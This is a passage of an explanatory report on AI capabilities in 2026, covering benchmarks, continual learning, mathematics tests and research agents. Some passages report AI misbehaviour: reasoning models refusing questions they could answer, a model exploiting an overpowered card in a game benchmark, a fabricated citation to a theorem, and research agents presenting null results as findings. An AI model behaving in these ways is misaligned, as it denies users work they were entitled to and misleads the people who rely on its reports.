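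| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four of GPT-5.6 Sol's longest runs with code. If those runs count as failures, its score is 88%. A much smaller reasoning model (30 billion parameters) had already dropped to about chance at 31 known terms when it couldn't run code.

Writing code helped because a computer carried out the steps, not because it made the models organise their thoughts or gave them another chance to revise. The researchers let small models solve one step with code, then switched off the ability to run it. On the next step, the models could still see their successful program and revise their answer up to three times, but they got at most 0.4% right, which is no better than guessing.

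This suggests that the frontier models had found the right method, since they could write programs that used it, but couldn't carry it out reliably thousands of times. The researchers did not test people, who would surely also fail if they had to do 4,000 evaluations in their heads. The experiment is good evidence that novelty and length are separate difficulties, and that a model's score on a long problem can depend more on its tools than on how well it understands the problem.

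Even with code, the test doesn't show that a model could recover a whole formula, because each question gives all the correct earlier terms and asks only for the next one. A model with 98% accuracy per term would have less than a 1% chance of getting 255 terms right in a row. But it could do much better by testing each proposed term on the 32 rows before moving on.

### Whether people have the same weakness

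Critics often take a model's failure on a slightly changed question as proof that it only matches patterns. This assumes that people reason properly and so would still answer correctly after such a change. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested that assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving the same everyday questions to 142 people and 46 language models.

Each question describes a short scene and offers two ways to complete it. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone chose "warmer". When the soup is on the table, the intended answer is "colder", but both people and models often got it wrong. They also did well when a wagon moved as Ali pushed it and they had to infer that he was beside it. But when told that Ali was in the wagon and asked what would happen if he pushed, they usually answered incorrectly.

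People got 71% of the answers right on average, where guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy depended on details that make no logical difference. If Ali turns around, a city or a painting to the north of him is still to the north. Yet people answered 64% of such questions correctly when they were about distant places and 58% when they were about nearby objects. The open model gemma-4-12b tended to do worse on the same types of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and theirs across types.

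Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. The researchers gave another 70 people a second try at questions they had answered wrongly, but the participants tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them. A few of these answers may be more sensible than the scoring allows. Listeners normally assume that speakers mention things for a reason, so someone told that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably infer that the soup was meant to be heated.

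The strongest models did better than people, with GPT-5.2 getting 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 90%, and their answers were less like people's. Gemma-4-12b, whose pattern of errors was the most human, got only 61% right. So the shared weakness is clearest in weaker models and seems to fade as models improve.

Studdiford and Lupyan also identified artificial neurons in the models that responded mainly to the particular things in a scene, and others that responded mainly to its abstract structure. When they disturbed each kind, they found that the neurons that responded to particular things contributed more to the models' resemblance to people. They conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can run the same experiment on human brains, and two systems can make similar errors for different reasons. But it does weaken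 the argument that a model cannot be reasoning if changing a word leads it to make mistakes, since the same argument would imply that people often aren't reasoning.

Training can also move models away from everyday human judgement. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested open models on 200 short arguments, some of which are valid in classical logic but sound absurd. For example, classical logic allows the conclusion "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" from "2 + 2 does not equal 5", because it counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Reasoning models accepted such arguments almost every time. Models without reasoning training, when prompted to think step by step, often came closer to everyday judgement than reasoning models did, even when both started from the same base model. Asking the reasoning models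 to use common sense helped only partly.

The everyday labels in this test came from annotators trained in logic, so they may not match what most people would say. Still, the result fits the idea that training models to reason about mathematics and code teaches them habits that suit formal problems. Whether accepting the blue car is a mistake depends on whether the person asking wanted formal logic.

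### Easy questions asked many times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test made up only of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short prompts about text and pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

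The test measures consistency as well as accuracy. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. A stricter score, family pass⁴, is the share of families in which the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, so all 16 answers must be correct. Under a looser score, family pass@4, one success in four attempts is enough.

The testers ran each prompt six times, which is more attempts than the measure needs. Family pass⁴ therefore builds on a measure from 2024 that calculates the probability that four attempts picked at random from the six would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, this probability is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five correct answers, it is 5 ÷ 15, so one wrong answer lowers a prompt's value from 1 to one third. Multiplying the values for the four prompts gives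 an estimate for the family.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on the looser family measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

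Part of the difference between the two scores is inevitable, because getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered all 16 correctly in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. This helps users who can learn which kinds of question to avoid, but repeating a question and taking the majority answer will help less than it would if errors were random.

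The way DeepMind chose the questions also lowers the scores. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to people. Current models must therefore fail ordinary easy questions considerably less often than these results suggest. The selection did not target the newest models directly, and according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release.

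Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the questions, below the 96% to 98% of the best models. The selection favoured people, because every seed had to be one that at least three of the four raters got right. The raters' 90.8% should not be compared with the models' 85.8%, because the raters did not have to be right 16 times. If their errors had been random, they would have got through only about 21% of families without a mistake. People's errors surely cluster as well, so the true figure would be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring it would be difficult, because people remember their earlier answers.

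The models' main weakness on this test is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. According to Faisal, 31% of the errors involved positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23% involved miscounted objects. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which o3 did well on grid puzzles presented as digits but badly on the same puzzles presented as pictures. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not require visual perception, because models received those games as text. The models taking Humanity's First Exam had no code or other tools, and a tool that enlarged part of a picture might prevent some of the visual errors.

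### Questions that have no answer

The unsolvable river crossings were an accident, but noticing that a problem can't be solved is useful. A customer may ask for a design that breaks the laws of physics, or a student may copy down half an exercise. An invented example is "A rectangle has an area of 24. What is its perimeter?" The perimeter is 20 if the sides are 4 and 6, but 22 if they are 3 and 8. The right response is to point out that the length of one side is missing.

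Sixty-four mathematicians tested this ability with SOOHAK, a set of 439 original problems. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that 99 of the problems are flawed, because they contradict themselves or leave out something the solver needs. On these, a model gets credit only for identifying the flaw. None of the tested models reached 50%. GLM-5, an open model, came closest, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Qwen3 models recognised fewer than 3% of the flaws.

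Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores almost steadily on the set's 340 sound problems, but neither brought a similar improvement in rejecting the flawed ones. The set's creators attribute this to developers not training models directly to reject flawed problems. In the usual training with a verifier, almost every problem has an answer and the model earns a reward for finding it, so it gains little from questioning the problem.

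The tested models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores may be out of date. The scores also don't show that people would do better, because the team's comparison with people used solvable problems. On those 79 problems, 25 people together solved 51% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 61%. The Decoder calls the flawed problems intentional but also says that reviewers flagged them during quality control. If some of them began as honest mistakes, the expert mathematicians who wrote them had overlooked the flaws.

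Counting how often a model declines to answer would be a poor substitute for SOOHAK's rule, because a model can learn to refuse without learning to tell what it knows. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models about news from 2023, which their training data covered, and from late 2025, which it did not. Models that had been through one kind of reasoning training refused 77.4% of the later questions and 73.6% of the earlier ones, and they hardly ever answered either correctly.

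Ozeki and colleagues found the opposite habit in one model. When models could answer "undetermined" as well as "yes" or "no", most rarely chose "undetermined", but this one did for up to 95% of the arguments of some types. A fairer test would pair each flawed problem with a sound version, such as the rectangle with and without the length of one side, and give credit only if the model solved the sound version and found the flaw in the other. A model that always answers or always refuses would then score zero.

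## Learning from little experience and keeping what is learned

GPT-6 Astra can solve most levels of a new ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer moves than the human baseline, but it retains nothing it learned once the session ends. A person who learned the same game could return a week later and still know how to play. Continual learning means gaining lasting skills from experience after training, without losing older ones. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories, and later models still have only two ways to learn something new. They can read it in their context, which is temporary, or a developer can change their parameters, which is slow and can damage existing knowledge.

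### Learning from text in the context

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience at six kinds of work. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more if it uses fewer.

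Suppose a database query returns a price of 1999 for some headphones, and a review mentions paying about $20 for them. Both facts are now in the model's context, the text from which it predicts the next token. When answering a later question, the model can read 2499 as $24.99 without checking. It has learned this from one observation with no change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. This is quick partly because the model was pretrained on many examples of databases that store prices in cents, and only has to recognise that this is another.

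The model retains what it learned only while the text is in its context. A new conversation starts with the same parameters but without the old context, so the model would have to discover the price format again. The context also has a maximum length, about a million tokens for several frontier models in 2026, and long tasks exceed it.

### Notes, retrieval and summaries

Developers work around these limits by saving text and putting it back into the context later. In the simplest method, the model writes notes in a file, and the harness shows them to the model at the next step or session. In retrieval, a program stores short statements from earlier work and inserts only the most relevant ones when a new question arrives. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary.

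All three methods require choosing what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. For example, if the saved note is "prices are in cents", without the detail that this applies only to electronics, the model will misread other prices by a factor of 100.

To measure how much such methods help, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. They calculated

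normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 25%. These are the average gains over the six kinds of work:

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, in its context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A history compacted by a coding assistant | 23.9% | 14.6% |
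| Ten retrieved memories (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook updated after each question (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notes and the playbook, but retrieval gave GPT-5.4 the same gain as the full history, and some margins of error are as wide as nine percentage points. The best system achieved only a quarter of the theoretical maximum improvement, though people might also fall well short of that maximum.

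Halfway through the database task, the table names and some column formats change, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the best at carrying useful knowledge over to a changed environment but slower to take in new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted within each environment but carried over almost nothing. On a task about the causes of disease outbreaks, none of the systems learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them.

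The models in this test came out between December 2025 and April 2026. Sonnet 4.6 was still first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in the autumn, but perhaps only because nobody had entered newer models.

### Learning by changing the parameters

To make a model keep a new skill, developers train it further on examples of that skill, which adjusts its parameters (also called weights) as pretraining did. They keep each adjustment small, because a change large enough to fit one example perfectly could disturb the model's predictions about everything else. Training may therefore require many varied examples to teach a fact that one sentence in the context could convey.

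Even small adjustments can damage a network's older skills. Suppose a network outputs a·x + b·y, with a = 1 and b = 1. It has already learned to answer 2 when x and y are both 1, and must now also learn to answer 3 when x = 1 and y = 0. Since y is zero, b has no effect on the new answer, so training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new problem right, but its answer to the old one has risen from 2 to 4. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would solve both problems, but training on the new example alone never finds that solution because the example contains no information about the old problem.

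A model trained on new material can lose abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the late 1980s. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in large models, particular abilities now usually erode slowly, which is harder to detect than a sudden collapse. A developer who trains a model on legal documents may see its legal answers improve and not notice for some time that its arithmetic has got worse.

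Mixing old examples with the new ones helps, as it would in the two-parameter network, but the developer needs the old data and must pay to train on it again. Retraining a frontier model from the start for every new body of knowledge would be far too expensive, so in practice companies collect new data for a while and then train an existing model further. Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, that automates this for open models. Its platform gathers feedback on a model's work inside a customer's applications and retrains the model on that feedback, for example to teach it the details of contract analysis.

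### Newer ways to avoid forgetting

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to update a model without training it again on its old data. *TFGN* (2026) reports almost no forgetting in an eight-billion-parameter model after three rounds of training on a billion tokens each. Its backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier material after later training, was −0.007. This result is self-reported, and three billion tokens is very little compared with pretraining.

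DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a proposal by Google researchers to give models a periodic "sleep" phase. While "awake", the model keeps new information in a short-term memory. During "sleep", it stops taking input, and the system adds small new modules to the network and trains them to reproduce what the model could do with its short-term memory. This leaves the older parameters largely unchanged. The model then trains on examples it has generated.

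A model can also take a more direct part in its own training. With SEAL, a 2025 method, a model writes its own training examples and then trains on them. In a November 2026 preprint from the University of Illinois and five other universities, an open model with 27 billion parameters edited some of its own parameters directly, with no training step. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody had independently replicated the result. Each session also started again from the original parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could build up skills this way over time.

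The same report describes a result from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably helped the model use ability it already had, rather than teaching it that much new mathematics.

### How much experience people and machines need

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 100 million by the age of 18. The number varies several-fold between families, and reading adds to it. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

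This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The model acquires a working knowledge of chemistry, law, programming and many languages, which no 18-year-old has. The child also learns from seeing, touching and talking to people who respond, which a word count omits. But children speak their first language fluently long before they have heard 100 million words, and a language model trained on only that much text would be far less capable than one trained on trillions of tokens.

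Video games allow a more direct comparison, because people and programs both learn them by playing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that a reinforcement learning program designed to seek out unfamiliar situations may need four million interactions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play. People usually figure out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

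The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since understanding a game's mechanics is easier than finishing it. The program also makes many more decisions per hour than a person does, with four million interactions in 37 hours, or 30 a second. Even so, 37 hours is short for reinforcement learning, which can take millions or even billions of simulated games.

A common objection to all such comparisons is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be fairer to compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together, and an adult learning a new game with a pretrained model doing the same. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that people's advantage is much smaller on that comparison.

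The usual reply is that evolution had to pass everything on through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019. The genome can't specify each of the brain's connections, let alone a vocabulary or the rules of a game. It can only hold instructions for growing a brain, along with tendencies such as paying attention to faces.

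The reply is right about facts, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a good method of learning may take little space. A few pages of code can specify how a neural network learns. The vast experience of evolution may have produced a compact method that works well with the kinds of objects, animals and people its learners would meet. That would explain why a child can learn language from so few words. It would also mean that people's efficiency comes from something small enough to fit in 750 megabytes, which engineers might find in another way.

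### Games that a model has not seen before

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues argued that people still learn unfamiliar games much faster than any AI system. They wrote that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen, the result is "almost certain failure". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Reinforcement learning systems become so specialised that changing the colours on the screen can make them fail. Planning programs like those for chess need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models were trained on text rather than sequences of game states and actions, and their successes often depend on software built for one game.

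Language models did badly in earlier tests. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, gave GPT-4o-mini the rules of 118 simple games, and the model failed most of the levels. Togelius said in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all the language models he had tested were terrible. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and later systems have done much better.

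The research organisation Epoch AI has run the closest test of the claim, using the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and they can play it as text because nearly everything happens through cards. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening segment once.

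In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an expert, who achieved 20 objectives. But their first attempts were not hopeless. Epoch AI guessed that a new player would achieve between zero and eight objectives, and expected the models to start off better than many beginners. "Almost certain failure" was a more accurate description of their ability to improve than of their ability to play.

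Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. A random player takes 3.5 fatigue a round and an expert takes 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The models also kept choosing the same few decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A strategy guide from an experienced player helped them complete just two to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that poor notes were only part of the problem. A more detailed guide later helped them more.

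GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page on one of the researchers, it scored perfectly in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, but no earlier model had worked out its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the test was meant to measure. Astra's published score comes from games without the card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models from Astra onwards have scored above the median person on average. The human group had only 13 people after two dropped out, and came from the researchers' own networks.

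A high score could still come from skill a model had before its first game. To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares scores from the last two playthroughs of a ten-playthrough run with scores from a run of only two. In July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, frontier models gained two to three objectives from it, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. So models had begun to learn from their own notes, though in tests up to September, extending runs from ten to 18 playthroughs added little.

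An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted, though it accepts that a different set-up might produce more learning.

"Almost certain failure" is no longer true as a general statement about language models. Astra has succeeded at a little-known board game and at ARC-AGI-3's private games, where its lower score of 62.7% came without software built for the games. But both tests present the game as text and let the player think between moves. Togelius and colleagues set a harder test, playing any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store after no more practice than a person would need. Many of those games require fast reactions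 and good vision, which Epoch AI's test and ARC-AGI-3 barely measure.

### Whether lasting learning is a missing piece

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that AI systems need to keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. On this view, no amount of training before release can be enough. Sutton says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things, "totally curable". The cure he has in mind draws on continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network, but that algorithm was designed mainly for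 a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has an interest in the claim.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AGI is about a decade away, partly because AI lacks continual learning. In 2025, the interviewer and writer Dwarkesh Patel compared giving a model notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and handing written advice to the next one. He argued that much of a skill can't be written down. A good employee becomes valuable over months by picking up hundreds of small corrections, which a model that starts each day with a page of instructions doesn't do.

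The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and improve the context. In-context learning already needs very few examples, and it can't damage older skills. If a model could keep years of work in its context, or find the relevant part when needed, its fixed parameters might matter little in practice. Programmer Simon Willison wrote after Astra's announcement that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing difficulty with long contexts, though he hadn't yet used the model.

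Letting a model keep more of its history does not always improve its performance. Epoch AI tested five models with two limits on how long their history could grow before compaction, 250,000 tokens and about 90% of the maximum. Only Claude Fable 5 benefited from the higher limit, and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower one. The models also had to compact several times in a single playthrough, so a game that takes a person one afternoon can generate several times as much text as the lower limit allows. A year of work would need very heavy compression or very good retrieval, and both depend on judging what will matter later.

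The gains at Earthborne Rangers between July and October support the context side, because they came from models using notes better, with no lasting change to their parameters after release. They don't yet answer Patel's objection, since a card game with a written rulebook suits written advice unusually well. A craft that depends on timing or touch would be harder to learn from notes.

Even if developers find a way to prevent forgetting, they have another reason to keep parameters fixed. They test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but Epoch AI points out that a model able to learn on the job could acquire such abilities afterwards. The Illinois preprint recommends that a person approve every model that has edited itself.

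## Unfamiliar situations in research, on the road and in the home

By design, every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed goal, and the same move always has the same effect. In research, traffic and housework, goals can change and the same action can have different effects. AI systems now work in all three, so we can check whether their skill with new puzzles carries over to situations that nobody designed as a test.

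### Ten problems from mathematicians' own work

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that came up in its contributors' own work. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the contributors have solved the questions but not yet posted the answers online. A model therefore can't have trained on the answers, though it may have trained on related results.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The organisers ran this second round themselves. In the trial round, in February 2026, anybody could try the problems, and the organisers couldn't check how much help the systems had received from people. Thirty specialists graded the second-round proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially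 flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see them.

The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six of the ten problems. It is a harness built by a team led from ETH Zurich, in which several models check and improve ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved five, as did a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. A Princeton harness based on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one, in a run with technical faults. Together, the systems solved seven. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of server errors, but ChatGPT solved it on its own. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven".

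The contributors also estimated how long their own solutions had taken:

| Problem | Time the contributors needed | Systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (computability theory) | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random processes) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | 4 to 5 months, including work on a wider conjecture | 2 of 3 |
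| 7 (combinatorial topology) | a few hours | 4 of 4 |

The time people needed was a poor guide to what the systems could do. ChatGPT solved the problem that had taken people months, at a cost of $11, while no system made substantial progress on the one that had taken them less than two weeks. Five problems are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason for caution about measures such as METR's time horizon, which grade tasks by how long they take people.

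Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, offers a different explanation. She thinks the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, and weren't necessarily harder (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, a news report in *Nature*).

Problem 2, which concerns the Möbius band, fits her explanation. The band is a strip of paper joined at the ends with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved, after about four years of intermittent work, that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he restated the question for a different kind of surface so that no system could just quote his theorem. He had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that solving it without the proof might take years. Three systems solved it by adapting his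 proof. Some copied his terminology and even the letters he used as labels, and none properly credited him.

Other solutions went beyond the contributors' own. Problem 5 was whether a certain randomly disturbed system can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different method from the contributors' and establishing a stronger intermediate result along the way. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The proof cost $313 to produce, whereas the contributors had needed several weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise.

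Problem 3 concerns an inequality that holds for some probabilities and fails for others. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a family of values that the contributors had not covered and that seems to be new. However, it missed a connection to an older conjecture that the contributors had used to prove the inequality for every sufficiently small value.

The failed proofs often covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest one. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

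### Why ten out of ten is a weak human baseline

The organisers of the maths test accepted only problems that a contributing mathematician had already solved, so in that sense people were bound to score ten out of ten. *Nature* nevertheless said in its headline that humans had outperformed AI, and Husain (2026) drew the same conclusion in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

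In First Proof, the person who set the baseline for a problem had also chosen the problem. Nobody asked Guth to solve Schwartz's problem, or either of them to work on random processes. A mathematician given 24 hours to solve all ten problems, which come from ten different fields, would probably solve very few. The claim that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 has a similar weakness, although at least two people had to solve each of its games without having seen it before.

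The selection of problems and models also put AI at a disadvantage. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten that made the final set, and the organisers dropped two other candidates whose answers followed easily from published work. The organisers also admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system. Harvard FAS reports that they turned down offers to test companies' internal models.

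A fair comparison would give each problem to specialists in its field who hadn't seen it, for a day or a week. They might do well, since one referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve Problem 1 in a few hours. This comparison would be expensive, because First Proof already needs thirty specialists just to mark the answers. It also wouldn't test the ability to find good questions, where people may still have an advantage. The contributors found the questions as well as the proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good questions at least as important as proving the answers, but they know of no way to test AI systems on it.

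### The October round

First Proof repeated the test in October 2026 with ten new problems, whose known proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight. It scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could cost points and a blank answer counted as zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists how many problems each system solved, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) names the underlying models:

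| System | Main models | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open model | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. The problems differed from June's, so the rise from six to nine might partly reflect easier questions, although the longer proofs suggest otherwise. According to First Proof (2026), costs also fell, from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June to $36 for Astra, and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil cost about fifty times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems. MerLean had access to Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness can also make a model perform worse.

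Siege declined to answer five of ten problems and got three of the other five right. Most models lacked this restraint when mathematicians gave them flawed questions, but here Siege also declined problems that other systems solved.

The referees still found the writing poor, and only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Poor writing makes a proof slow to check, and checking matters more when nobody knows the answer in advance. AI systems have since proved results that no person had, but Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, reports that some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. Mathematicians can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study that found the Lean version of one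 celebrated OpenAI proof didn't match the accompanying paper, so the computer had verified a different proof from the one people were reading.

### Research without a fixed target

Each First Proof question is new but includes the statement to be proved. In much of science, the researcher also has to decide what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through a long task unaided. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

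They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions, proposed lines of work close to the authors' own, and done all the programming without help. But they failed to judge what evidence would be enough. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and when an effect didn't appear, they reported its absence as a finding.

To see why that is a mistake, suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. On a test of 40 questions, this adds two correct answers on average. But chance typically moves the score by about three, so the test will often show no improvement even though the method works. On a test of 4,000 questions, the method would add 200 correct answers on average, while chance would typically move the score by only about 29.

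The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, as instructed, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their results instead of designing better experiments. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with time to spare and less than half of the $3,000 spent. Better feedback would probably not have saved these papers, because the agents didn't start over when the feedback they received called for it.

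The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of human submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that its decisions are partly random. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from borderline, and both reviewers were confident in them.

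The comparison with humans is again uneven, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and the agents had six days. Nobody tested what a researcher new to the question could do in six days. Two papers are also a small sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly badly on one of them with a different harness. Both models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for newer models.

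AI agents do much better when research has a fixed numerical target. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as making a small language model train more efficiently. An agent can try hundreds of variations of its solution to such a task and keep whatever raises the score. It can't do that with a question such as "is this evidence convincing?" unless somebody finds a reliable way to score the answer.

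### Rare events on the road

A driver's goals are clear, but mistakes can kill, so a driverless car can't learn to handle a new situation by trial and error. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis and relies on three safeguards for unusual events.

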